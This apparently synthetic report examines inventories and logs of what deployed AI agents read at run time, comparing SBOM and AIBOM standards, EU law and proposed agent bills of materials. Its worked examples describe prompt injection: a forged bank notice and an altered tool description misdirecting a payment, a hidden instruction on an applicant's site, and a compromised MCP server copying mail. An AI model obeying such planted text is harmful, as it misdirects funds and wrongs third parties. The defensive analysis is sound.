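# Inventories of what deployed AI agents read at run time

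## What an agent reads, and what an inventory of it would record

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can call tools, read what they return and act on it. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle paperwork. In all of this work, the agent acts on text that it receives only while running, including web pages, emails, files, notes from earlier sessions and the descriptions of its own tools. This text is the agent's runtime context, and each place it comes from (a website, an inbox, a folder of files) is a context source. An inventory of runtime context records those sources and what the agent took from them.

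The idea of an inventory for agents comes from the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components that many software makers keep. Some now extend the list to models and datasets as an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). Whether an organization can keep a comparable record of what its agents read, one an auditor could rely on, depends first on how text reaches the model.

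### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only takes in text and produces more text. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how a surrounding program turns it into an agent. The program fills the model's context window, the text the model can take in at one time. The model generates text until it finishes its answer or writes a tool call in an agreed format. The program intercepts the call, runs the tool (such as a web search or a shell command) and appends the result to the context window. The model then continues from the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

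A model keeps nothing from one call to the next. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026) points out that the program therefore has to resend whatever history the next decision needs. Everything that influences the model at run time reaches it through the input to some call, so a program that saved every input would have every word the model read. Those saved inputs would not necessarily show where the words came from, because an email, a policy and an old note may simply follow one another in the input. Peleg Pelc and colleagues also found no standard way of describing how programs put such inputs together. Developers explain it in loose prose or diagrams, or leave others to work it out from the code.

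### How text reaches the model

Suppose an office agent at a small manufacturer has to pay an invoice. An email in the accounts inbox contains a supplier's bill for 4,200 euros and a note that the supplier's bank account has changed. The agent opens the supplier's web page to compare the account number. It reads the company's payment policy, a file in a repository (a shared folder that keeps old versions), and retrieves a memory it stored in the spring, which contains the old account number. Then it pays the new account. A week later the supplier writes to ask why it hasn't received the money.

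The agent had already read a good deal before it got to any of these four sources. The program puts a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, in front of every call. The system prompt for the coding agent Codex is several hundred lines long, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a walkthrough of a session with its coding agent Claude Code, gives representative sizes. About 7,850 tokens (words or pieces of words) are loaded before the user types a 45-token request, and more than half of them belong to a system prompt that the user never sees.

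Rule files and memory files also load at the start. People write the rule files, and the agent writes the memory files as notes to itself. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation shows how hard it can be to work out which files load. Rule files can import other rule files, up to four hops deep, and a rule file in a subfolder loads only when the agent accesses something in that subfolder. By default, Claude Code reads a project's shared AGENTS.md file only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working folder or above it. So if the payment policy is in AGENTS.md and one clerk adds a CLAUDE.local.md with private notes, the agent stops loading the policy for that clerk but still loads it for everyone else.

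The agent reads the email and the web page through tools while it works. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents that keep only references, such as file paths, stored queries and links, and load the contents when a step needs them.

Tool descriptions are a less obvious route. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside programs, which it calls servers. A server supplies each tool with a plain-language description that helps the model choose which tool to use. MCP's July 2026 specification, *Tools* (2026), allows a server's list of tools to change over time and to differ between callers with different permissions. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that editing a description can change how the agent behaves without changing any code or version number. In the invoice case, it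 might be enough to add a line to the payment tool's description telling the model to prefer the most recent account number.

Agents also read what other agents write. In Anthropic's walkthrough, the main agent hands some research to a sub-agent with its own context window. The sub-agent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns 420 tokens. If the office agent delegated the check of the supplier's website this way, its context might contain one sentence confirming the account number and none of the page's text.

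When a session grows too long for the context window, the program has a model summarize it. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) uses a summarizing prompt which warns that the summary will replace the whole history and that the agent will see nothing else. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also rereads up to five recently modified files after a summary, but rules loaded with a particular folder are summarized along with everything else. In the invoice example, suppose the policy requires a phone call before anyone pays a changed account, and the summary drops that clause. A log would correctly show that the agent had read the policy, even though the clause was no longer in the model's context at the time of payment.

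The model receives all of these texts in much the same way. Models cannot reliably separate a user's instructions from ones that an attacker has planted in a web page or an email, as Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledged on the project's blog. The same post attributes the risk to the whole session, since users combine tools from several servers. For example, a forged bank notice can do little damage if the agent can only read email, but it can do more if the session also includes a payment tool.

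### A supply chain that forms at run time

An ordinary program draws on a narrower set of things than an agent does. Its makers choose the libraries, the build fixes each one to an exact version, and the list holds for every copy they ship. In *SoK*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe what an agent draws on as a runtime supply chain, meaning the documents, data and tools that it picks up as it works and that then shape what it does.

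Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI travel agent asked to book a flight to a conference in Berlin and a hotel nearby. It searches the web for hotels and finds a blog claiming that one of them offers a corporate discount through an outside service. The agent then downloads and runs a software library that the blog recommends. Nobody could have listed the blog or the library when the company deployed the agent, because nobody knew the agent would come across them. Yang and colleagues add that the chain can also form a loop, as when one agent writes something to a shared wiki that another agent later reads as a source.

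They conclude that such a supply chain is open-ended and that nobody can enumerate it. That is right about future runs but too strong about finished ones, which consist of a finite number of calls that a program can count. *ClawBench* (2026) gave agents 153 everyday online tasks and recorded a median of 37 to 61 browser tool calls and 535 to 718 web requests per run, depending on the model. Many of those requests presumably fetched images and scripts that never reached the model. Office work looks similar in length. The 94 tasks that seven companies contributed to *AlphaEval* (2026) took 46 turns on average, mostly over PDFs, spreadsheets and text files. A program can easily log this much activity, but a person who has to review it for every invoice will not keep up.

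How open-ended the chain is also depends on the job. Zhang and colleagues argue that when an agent works in one persistent project, the project mostly determines what the agent should read. The invoice job falls between their case and the Berlin trip. The company knows in advance about the inbox, the repository and the memory store, and it could list its regular suppliers' websites, but not the emails that have not yet arrived.

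Existing bills of materials do not cover this, and no one designed them to. They show a buyer which products contain a vulnerable package. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) observes that they do not show which agent session introduced a change, or which model and tools it used.

### Four levels of record

An organization can keep a more or less detailed record of what its agents read. Each of the four levels below builds on the previous one and takes more work.

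| Record | What it holds | What it answers about the invoice | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source register | A list, kept in advance, of the sources an agent may read, with an owner for each | May the payments agent read supplier websites, and who is responsible for the policy file? | Whether the agent read either of them for this invoice |
| Access log | Each item an agent read, with the time and the run | Did the agent open the policy before it paid? | What the policy contained at that moment |
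| Content snapshot | A stored copy of each item as the agent saw it | Which account number was in the web page text that the model received? | Whether that number made any difference |
| Influence estimate | A measure of how much an item changed what the agent did | Would the agent have paid the old account if the email had been missing? | Whether the agent was right to rely on the email |

The register takes little effort, but it records only what is available to an agent. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) distinguishes this kind of inventory from a record of what took part in a particular run. The register is also coarse. Its single entry for the accounts inbox names the employee who looks after it, but anyone who has the address can put text into the inbox.

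An access log lists what the agent opened in a particular run. It identifies each item by a path or web address, and the content there can change, as Zhang and colleagues note about rule files. The repository's version history solves this problem for the payment policy, provided that the log includes the version, but the supplier's web page has no such history.

Even an unchanged web address does not reliably show what the model received. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* between September and November 2026. They set up their own web servers, planted a unique code in every page, asked commercial AI search services about the pages and compared the answers with the servers' logs. The services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI downloaded every file in all eight formats, but OpenAI's then rejected four of the formats, including Word documents. xAI's used only the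 first half megabyte of a long page. None of the three picked up text that a page adds with JavaScript, the code that runs in a visitor's browser. If the supplier's site displays its account number that way, an auditor who opens the page will see a number that the agent did not.

These services answer from stored copies, which can be out of date. When Chen and colleagues asked repeatedly about public counters that only go up, OpenAI's answers lagged the true value by about an hour, xAI's by about eight hours and Anthropic's by about eleven, while Google's were almost always current. Even after OpenAI's service had fetched the updated version of a page, about 60% of its follow-up answers still reflected the old one. A snapshot is therefore useful only if the program takes it from the text that went to the model, rather than from a later visit to the same address. Customers depend on the vendor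 for that text. In these tests, Anthropic's fetch tool returned the exact text and the time of retrieval, while the other three services gave no time.

Snapshots take up storage space. *The Hidden Footprint* (2026) measured a deployed agent that prepares supply-chain quotes and found 442 megabytes of stored data for eight tasks, two thirds of it traces, logs and debugging output. The median task produced 715 kilobytes, but the 90th percentile was 81 megabytes. To save space, an organization can keep only a hash of each text, a short fingerprint that identifies it. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that a given copy of the supplier's page is the one the agent read, but can't recover the page from the hash if nobody kept a copy.

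None of this shows that a source made a difference. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports that logs from the design program Adobe Express can confirm that a search worked but cannot yet show whether the user or the agent used the results. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, uses separate terms for a step that *used* an item and a step that *depended on* it. A program can log use, but dependence is always an inference, which someone has to support by running the task again without the item, altering the item, or tracking how information flows from it.

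In the invoice example, the obvious experiment is to delete the email and run the agent again several times, since a model's output varies from run to run. But if a fraudster had also changed the web page to give the new account number, deleting either source alone might leave the payment unchanged. Someone who tested one source at a time would then conclude that neither had any influence, even though together they caused the whole loss. Influence also differs from justification. Wang and colleagues give the example of a false memory that causes an action but provides no support for it.

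### What makes an inventory good

Coverage is the share of the sources actually read that the inventory lists:

coverage = (sources read and listed) ÷ (sources read)

If the manufacturer's register includes the inbox, the policy repository and the supplier's site but omits the memory store, it covers 75% of the four sources in the story. Counting the system prompt and the tool descriptions would lower the figure. Coverage is difficult to calculate because it requires an independent account of what the agent read. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) analyzed 153 session logs from workshops and counted 5,816 tool calls. Only 4% went through the dedicated web-fetching tool, while 47% went through the shell, where the agents also retrieved web material with the command-line program curl. A log of the web-fetching tool alone would have missed the curl retrievals. MCP leaves a similar gap because a tool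 may return links to resources that do not appear in the server's own list. Coverage also means little unless the entries are reasonably specific, since a register with the single entry "the public web" would cover every website.

An inventory is accurate if its entries give the right owner, version and content. MCP does not guarantee that server names are unique, so an entry that identifies a server by name alone can point to the wrong one.

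Freshness is how closely the record matches what the agent reads now. The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that a server notify subscribed programs when its tools change. For web pages, a log needs to record both when the service fetched the text and when the model received it, because without the fetch time an eleven-hour-old copy of a page looks new.

The remaining test is whether an auditor can check the record without trusting its author. Wang and colleagues grade records by origin. The program that runs the agent emits some records automatically, and a person or another model infers others afterwards. Wang and colleagues rank the agent's own statements as the weakest, such as a report by the office agent that it consulted the payment policy. They also consider how a record is protected against later changes. A plain log has no protection, a tamper-evident one reveals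 alterations, and an attested one is independently guaranteed. None of the descriptions they reviewed established that records were tamper-evident or attested. This matters in practice for the missing 4,200 euros because the employee who administers the agent may also be able to edit its log.

Chen and colleagues faced a similar problem because they could not see inside the services they tested. They used codes that no model could guess and logs from servers they controlled. An auditor could adapt this method by putting such a code in the payment policy, giving the agent a test invoice that requires it to quote the code, and checking whether the access log shows the read. This would test the logging from outside, but it could not reconstruct what happened in a payment that had already gone wrong.

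## What software and AI inventory standards and laws require

The US government published a baseline for software inventories in 2021, and the G7 countries have since extended the idea to AI. Most of the texts that followed are guidance, which a company can ignore unless a customer writes it into a contract. A few are European Union laws, and the one that comes closest to covering runtime context will not apply until December 2027. Based on these texts, a customer or regulator can ask today for a detailed account of the code in the manufacturer's payments agent, but very little about the emails, web pages and memories the agent acts on.

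### The software bill of materials, 2021 to 2026

In July 2021 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, listed the minimum elements of an SBOM, which are the facts that any SBOM should contain and the practices that should go with them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the current version, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, on 29 July 2026 with 17 partners, including the cybersecurity agencies of Germany, France and India. It sets out what buyers should request and what suppliers should deliver, but it creates no legal duty.

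The 2021 list had seven data fields. Five describe each component in the product: its name, supplier, version, other identifiers and relationship to other components. The other two record who wrote the SBOM and when. CISA kept all seven, with some new names and definitions, and added ten. Each component's entry now also needs a license, a hash and the name of the hash algorithm. The other seven new fields describe the SBOM itself and include its author's digital signature, the tool that generated it and the stage of the product's life when the author ran that tool.

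These fields describe some things better than others. The table shows them filled in for a PDF-reading library inside the payments agent and for the supplier's web page.

| Component field | A PDF-reading library | The supplier's web page |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The name its maintainers gave it | The page's title |
| Producer | The project that maintains it | The supplier, unless someone else has altered the page |
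| Version | 4.2.1 | None; the time of retrieval is the nearest thing |
| Identifier | An entry in a public naming scheme for packages | A web address, which stays the same when the text changes |
| Hash | The same for everyone who installs the same file | Different after every edit |
| Dependency relationship | The agent cannot open invoices without it | The agent runs without it |
| License | Usually comes with the package | Often missing |

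The dependency row is the hardest to apply to what an agent reads at run time. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs in order to operate. The payments agent would keep working without the supplier's page, so the page is not a dependency in this sense, even though the agent may send 4,200 euros to whatever account number it finds there. The hash field is also hard to apply, because CISA defines it for executable files and the agent usually reads a web page or an email as text.

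CISA also expects a new SBOM with every release, even one that only updates a dependency, and a corrected SBOM if its author later finds a mistake. This schedule suits a product whose contents change only when its maker ships a new build. It works less well for cloud services, which change so often that, CISA concedes, a new SBOM each time may overwhelm both the supplier and the customer. CISA suggests that these suppliers offer snapshots through a programming interface instead. An agent's code may stay the same for a month while new mail arrives every few minutes. The SBOM would be correct for the whole month but would not show that a forged bank notice had arrived.

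The rule on missing information applies better to agents. The 2021 version had a single category of "known unknowns", which organizations found ambiguous. CISA now wants an SBOM's author to state whether a missing fact is unknown or deliberately withheld, and a buyer may treat the SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds something essential. If the vendor of the payments agent kept the system prompt secret, the vendor's inventory would mark the prompt's text as withheld, while the manufacturer's would mark it as unknown. Readers of either list would at least learn that the agent follows standing instructions that the manufacturer has never seen.

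The NTIA's 2021 version required only top-level dependencies, which are the components a developer chooses directly. In the 2026 version, CISA asks for all components, including the ones that other components bring with them. An SBOM may leave out files that contain no code, although it may include ones that matter for security, such as configuration files.

The exception makes sense for icons and help pages, but it suits agents poorly because a rule file contains no code and still steers what the agent does. A rule file is arguably a kind of configuration file, but listing those is optional. Two vendors could therefore sell the same agent with the same rule files, and both would meet the baseline even if only one listed the files.

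Suppliers mostly write SBOMs in one of two formats, SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) and CycloneDX. Both are open international standards that programs and people can read. The 2021 version also named a third format, SWID tags, which CISA dropped because few tools support them. CISA advises buyers to accept any widely used format that works with the others.

The new signature field shows that nobody has changed the list since its author signed it, but not that the list was complete. CISA puts accuracy and completeness outside the scope of the minimum elements. It suggests that buyers who want to check use tools that analyze the finished program and look for components missing from the list. These tools make mistakes, but buyers can run them because every customer has a copy of the program. A finished agent run leaves nothing comparable to analyze, so once the program discards the context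 window, an auditor can examine only what somebody recorded during the run.

### What a reader can conclude from a missing entry

CISA wants SBOMs to be complete partly so that, when someone reports a new vulnerability in a component, a reader whose SBOM does not list that component should be able to conclude that the vulnerability does not affect them. Suppose researchers find a flaw in the PDF-reading library, and a company runs 800 programs. Its security team can search the 800 SBOMs, find the library in 12 of them, and save most of the time by not having to investigate the other 788 programs.

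The reasoning is simple enough to write down. Let C be the set of components in a program, L the set of components on its list, and x the component with the flaw:

x is not in L, and every member of C is in L; therefore x is not in C.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) can show that a component is absent only if it lists every component in the software. If it covers only 95% of them, a flawed library that isn't listed may be among the missing 5%. The reader and the author must also use the same name for a component, so CISA asks for at least one identifier from a common scheme, and for all of them if a component has several. Finally, the components must stay the same between the day the author writes the list and the day the reader consults it, so each release needs its own SBOM.

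A positive answer is less conclusive, because a program can contain a flawed library without ever using the flawed part. Suppliers state in separate security advisories, for example in the VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) format, whether a vulnerability affects a given product. Similarly, an access log records what an agent read, while an influence estimate addresses whether that material affected what the agent did.

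Now suppose the manufacturer's bank warns that fraudsters have put false account numbers on a certain supplier portal and are emailing forged notices to accounts departments. The manufacturer's source register has two entries for the payments agent, "the web" and "employee inbox". The portal is part of the web, so the agent may have read it, but the same is true of every other web page. The register therefore can't show that the agent did not read a particular page. The inbox entry has the same problem, because the forged notice may or may not have been among the messages. In terms of the formula, the second premise holds, but the first can never be true for anything on the web.

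When a broad entry is missing from an agent's register, the omission can rule out a whole class of source, but a listed entry cannot show whether the agent read a particular item within that class. Suppose the manufacturer has another agent that answers staff questions about holidays. Its register lists only a folder of personnel policies, and the program blocks access to everything else. The manufacturer can then rule out a direct visit to the portal without opening a log. This depends on the block, since a register typed from memory would not stop the agent from reading other things. Even with the block, the agent could have read text from the portal if a clerk had copied it into one of the policies.

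To check whether the payments agent read a particular item, the manufacturer needs an access log. If the log identifies every message and page the agent opened, and a search for the forged notice finds nothing, then the agent did not open that notice in any completed run the log covers. Hashes would let the manufacturer search for the notice's text wherever it appeared, but they match only exact copies. This suits a software library, because its maintainers give everyone the same file, but a fraudster can change one word in each email and produce a different hash each time. With content snapshots, the manufacturer could search for the false account number. So for runtime context, the inference that makes an SBOM valuable works well only with stored text, the third of the four levels of record.

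### The G7 list for AI systems

CISA's minimum elements apply to AI systems as they do to other software, but CISA did not add any fields for AI. A companion text, *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, provides them. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which consists of cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries, published it in May 2026 in collaboration with the European Commission. The text has seven clusters of elements, which supplement an ordinary SBOM and are not mandatory.

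| Cluster | Elements | What it describes | Where something an agent reads could appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The inventory itself: its author, tool, date and signature | Nowhere |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole system: its components, data flow and intended use | Databases among the components; outside services in the data flow |
| Models | 13 | Each model: its version, hash, training and license | Nowhere, though the amount of text a model can take in may appear |
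| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset: its origin, content, sensitivity and hash | Possibly a document collection that the agent searches |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system | The agent's tools, as software |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications and known vulnerabilities | Nowhere, though defenses against planted instructions may appear |
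| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime | Nowhere |

The clusters in the official lists add up to 50 elements, although *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, gives the number as 48.

The "system data flow" element covers runtime sources most directly. It calls for a link, reference or description showing how data moves between the parts of the system. Examples from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group include the programming interfaces of outside services, the protocols agents use to communicate with one another, and "web grounding" (a model looking things up on the web). The manufacturer could state in a few lines that the agent receives mail from the accounts inbox, reads the policy repository, and exchanges data with supplier websites.

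That would be most of a source register, though without an owner for each source. But the manufacturer could also write only that the system retrieves information from the web. The element's description doesn't rule this out, though it is no better than an entry that reads "the web".

The neighboring element on data usage may link to documentation about what the system's interfaces log. A customer could learn from that documentation that an access log exists, but not what it contains.

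The dataset cluster would hold more detail if someone applied it to the policy repository, because it has fields for origin, creator, sensitivity and a hash. The group defines the cluster as covering datasets used throughout a model's life cycle, which seems broad enough to include the repository, but the uses it mentions are training, fine-tuning and evaluation. A vendor could reasonably list the repository or leave it out.

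No element specifically covers system prompts, rule files or stored memories. The payments agent saved the old account number to its memory store in the spring. The inventory would list that store only if the author counted it as one of the system's databases, and even then it would not list the number.

The group also considered an element for a system's level of autonomy, or how much it may decide by itself, but left it out. It recognized that this information was relevant to security, particularly for agents, because it would help in judging how much damage a compromised system could do. It also noted that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently, for instance through safety rules. Without this element, two versions of the payments agent could have identical entries for inbox, website and repository, even if one drafts transfers for an employee to approve and the other sends the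 money itself. A forged email would be far more dangerous with the second version.

### The argument for AIBOMs

Friedman and Leiserson want governments to work toward requiring AI bills of materials (AIBOMs). Friedman led the US government's work on software bills of materials (SBOMs) at the NTIA and later at CISA, and the memo applies lessons from that effort. When someone discovers a problem in a model or dataset, an organization with an AIBOM can quickly find out which of its systems contain it. Buyers can also see what a product is made of and favor suppliers that use better-documented components, which gives suppliers a reason to improve. Friedman and Leiserson also have the strategic aim of establishing that supply-chain risk extends to the data and models behind critical systems.

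They say the G7 text identifies useful categories but doubt that it can serve as a baseline. They argue that the list sets no minimum because it is explicitly not mandatory, and that some of its elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. They also object that the working group did not base its text on broad input from industry and other users. They see no agreement yet on which facts every supplier should provide, even though SPDX and CycloneDX can already describe models and datasets.

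Friedman and Leiserson propose working on supply and demand together. Suppliers, customers, researchers and public agencies would agree on the minimum elements of an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), while governments and large buyers would start requiring suppliers to keep internal records of their AI components. Without demand, the standard-setting could drag on as an academic exercise. If buyers demanded AIBOMs before anyone had agreed on the contents, suppliers would have to produce a different document for each customer. If buyers required only internal records, they would have to trust the supplier's word that the records exist, though Friedman and Leiserson think contract law and penalties for false claims can reduce this risk.

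Their draft legislation names 21 fields for officials to consider. Many of the largest commercial model makers treat training data as a trade secret, so several of the fields about data sources will often be empty for the most widely used models. The proposal would keep these fields anyway and have suppliers record what is missing, which is meant to shift norms toward disclosure by making the gaps visible.

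The draft is most useful for agents because of its scope. It covers datasets used for training and also those used for "retrieval" and "grounding", meaning material that a system looks up while it works. The policy repository would clearly count. The draft also has to address how to identify something that keeps changing. Friedman and Leiserson note that hashing can be difficult for very large datasets and for collections such as the documents in a shared repository. They allow any cryptographic identifier that identifies the specific version and shows that nobody has tampered with it.

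The policy repository already has such an identifier. A version-control system computes an identifier for each saved state of a folder from its contents, and CISA accepts these "commit hashes" as component identifiers. The accounts inbox is harder to identify because a single hash over all its messages would be out of date when the next message arrived. Separate hashes for each message would stay valid, but the resulting record would be much closer to an access log than to a bill of materials.

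Friedman and Leiserson also distinguish the supplier of a dataset, from whom the AI company directly obtained it, from the data's origin. They expect software to handle the supplier field fairly easily but warn that the origin may be unavailable or difficult to verify. The same distinction applies to the email about the changed bank account. The company knows which mail service delivered it, but an inventory cannot establish who wrote it, which is what matters in the case of the missing 4,200 euros.

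The memo's model contract clause would cover more than the G7 list. A contractor would have to keep an inventory of everything "incorporated into or configured as part of" the AI system, including software, models, datasets, retrieval resources, tools and services. That covers the repository, the memory store and any MCP server that someone connected. It less clearly covers a supplier's web page that the agent found through a search, because nobody incorporated or configured the page. But the next paragraph of the clause requires the inventory to be good enough to assess new risks to components that the system "relied upon", and a lawyer could argue that the payments agent relied on the page. A company that wants its vendor to record web pages and messages would do better to name them explicitly.

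According to the paper, an AIBOM shows the parts of a system but gives only an incomplete picture of its activity and condition at any given time. For agents, this is because they draw on outside data, tools and feedback, connect to services through MCP, and may start other agents that exist only for the length of a task. The paper describes methods for managing these risks during operation as promising but too new to require for every AI system.

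That judgment is fair for a universal mandate, but it applies less to a single company that runs its own agent and can save every input to the model.

### Inventories and records in European law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes part of this guidance mandatory. As CISA notes, it requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level dependencies, which is a lower minimum than CISA's and similar to that of the American list of 2021. As adopted, the Act applies this duty from 11 December 2027. If the payments agent is such a product and uses the PDF-reading library directly, its maker will have to list that library. The duty requires none of the four levels of record for runtime context, because it covers the product's components and not what the product reads.

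Article 30 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, seems more relevant because it concerns the use of data. An organization that decides how to use personal data must keep a written record of its processing activities and show it to the regulator on request. The record must list the purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, the recipients and any transfers outside the EU. Where possible, it must also include deletion deadlines and a general description of security measures.

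For the payments agent, the record might state that the company processes contact and bank details of suppliers' staff to pay invoices, and shares them with its bank. Article 30 does not require the record to name the inbox, website or memory store from which the agent took those details, so it falls short of a source register. A company could add a sources column, since it has to maintain the record anyway, but the record would still leave out sources without personal data, such as most rule files.

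The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a record of what a system reads. Its logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the fields where systems can be high-risk. The duties would cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but normally not one that pays a manufacturer's invoices.

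The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk AI system be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, to monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and to letting the organization that uses it monitor its operation. For most systems, the article does not specify which events must be logged.

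It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as a system that compares faces from a street camera with a police watchlist. At a minimum, such a system must be able to log when each use began and ended, the reference database it checked, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This is an access log for one kind of source, plus a snapshot of some of the input. The minimum does not include the contents of the database at the time, so if the police add or remove a face the next day, an auditor who opens the database will see a different list from the one the system checked.

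A woman who finds no image of herself in this minimum log also cannot tell whether the system never scanned her face or scanned it without finding a match. Keeping every scanned face would answer her question, but it would reduce everyone's privacy.

How the general duty applies to an agent is debatable. Suppose the agent that ranks job applicants also reads their personal websites, and one applicant has hidden an instruction on his site to rank him first. The website surely counts as input data, since the Act's definition, given in Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, an annotated copy of the law, includes data that a system directly acquires and uses to produce an output. The hidden instruction could put the other applicants at a disadvantage, and nobody could investigate this if the log showed only times and rankings. On this reading, the system should at least log which sites it read.

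However, Article 12 explicitly requires logging of the data source and the input only for remote biometric systems. Lawmakers evidently knew how to require these details and did not do so for other systems. A vendor that logs the start and end of each run, the rankings and any errors could plausibly claim to comply. A stricter reading, which would also require an access log, fits the article's purposes better, but the wording does not compel it. The general duty therefore requires some kind of event log. It would require an access log only if a regulator or court adopted the stricter reading.

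Guidance may settle the question. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, includes the Act's Articles 12 and 26 in the guidelines that the European Commission must write. It also acknowledges that the technical standards for high-risk systems are late. In the meantime, AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, has published non-binding recommendations on keeping records.

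Other articles determine who keeps the logs. Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Providers are the companies that develop a high-risk system, or have it developed, and put it on the market under their name. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change the period. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If the employer runs the ranking agent on a vendor's service, the vendor may hold the record of which pages the agent fetched while the employer holds the record of whom it invited to an interview, and each would comply by keeping only the record it holds.

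Six months is also short for an agent with a memory. If the ranking agent saved a note about an applicant in March and used it to reject her in November, the November log might show that it read the note, but the March log, which contained the note's source, could already be gone.

Independently of any logs, Article 26 also requires a deployer that controls the input data to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. An employer can hardly do this without knowing which sources the agent uses, so in practice it needs something like a source register. But the article does not require a written one, and the employer has little control over applicants' websites.

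None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses that the National Law Review lists. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore buy a ranking agent in November 2027 and never have to keep these logs unless the agent's design changed significantly.

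## Proposed bills of materials for agents

No law in force requires the manufacturer to list what its payments agent reads, and the G7 elements leave most of those sources optional. If the company wants such a list, it has to choose a format or design one. Researchers have proposed several formats, mostly in 2026. They justify their designs mainly by how agents are built, and hardly any have tested them on agents that a company has deployed. Most of the names combine "agent" or "AI" with "BOM", so they are easy to confuse, but the designs differ on what counts as part of an agent. Some cover what is in place when the agent starts, while others try to track what it picks up afterwards.

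### What is in place at the start

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and concluded that SBOMs leave out much of what determines an agent's behavior. Chu's proposed Agent Bill of Materials (ABOM) would keep the usual entries for software packages and add three more kinds of entry. The first covers model weights and fine-tuning data, because a model's behavior is hard to predict from its version number. The second covers system prompts and the memory an agent starts with, which aren't part of any software package. The third covers tool servers, because a server can put new instructions into the agent's context at any time.

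Chu's sample entry is for an MCP server that manages files. It gives the server's name and version, a hash, its permissions (to read one folder and write to another), a signature on its manifest (the server's description of what it offers), and the date of its last security audit. A similar entry for the manufacturer's payment tool could record whether the agent drafts transfers or sends them, which the G7 list has no place for. The permissions would have to be more specific than in Chu's example, since permission to "write" could mean either.

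The ABOM requires a hash of each system prompt and a note of whether the text came from the developer, the operator or a template. The vendor of the payments agent could publish the hash but keep the prompt secret, and the manufacturer would still see when the prompt changed. Customers can't hash a commercial model's weights because they never receive them. Chu suggests that the provider issue a certificate tying the model's name to one version of its online service, much as a web certificate ties a domain name to a key, though the customer then has to trust the provider.

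The ABOM's memory field is optional and holds a hash of the memory's initial state. A hash taken when the manufacturer installed the agent would cover an empty store and miss the account number that the agent saved in the spring. A hash taken at the start of every run would cover the number, but it would change whenever the agent saved anything, without showing whether the agent had added a delivery date or a bank account. A separate hash for each note would be more useful. The ABOM has no fields for emails, web pages or shared documents, which could appear in it only through the tools that fetch them.

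Chu describes the ABOM as a conceptual specification and writes that no prototype tool accompanies it. The survey's supplement does contain a machine-readable schema with a validator, two example documents and 12 tests. Such a validator checks the form of a list, so it can reject an entry with no version number but can't detect that the list omits a server.

Chu's main example of an attack that an ABOM would expose is a compromised MCP server for the email service Postmark. The server blind-copied each outgoing message to an attacker. Chu overstates the case in calling such attacks "structurally undetectable" without an ABOM, since by Chu's own account someone eventually detected this one. A program that compared hashes before each session could have shown earlier that the server had changed since its last review, though not whether the change was malicious. Chu also concedes that, even with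 an ABOM, a vendor may sign a server that an attacker has already compromised, and a server may change its tool descriptions after the check.

An ordinary SBOM would also not reveal that a tool description had been altered, because the package version numbers would stay the same. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* therefore counts tool descriptions, prompt templates and the model itself as parts of an agent's supply chain.

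Staff at Aurite AI wrote that paper about a control system the company runs in a few private pilots. An agent has to ask the system for permission before each action. The system verifies the agent's identity, applies the customer's policy and writes the decision to a signed log. It does not yet check the agent's components. The company has a separate tool for that, also in a private pilot, but has not connected it to the permission step. In the paper's worked example, an agent emails a summary to a business partner, and no step establishes which model, tool descriptions or package versions the agent was using. If someone had replaced one of the agent's dependencies the day before, every step would run the same way. In the invoice case, the log could correctly record that the policy allowed a payment of 4,200 euros but not record the altered description that led to it.

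### What the agent loads as it runs

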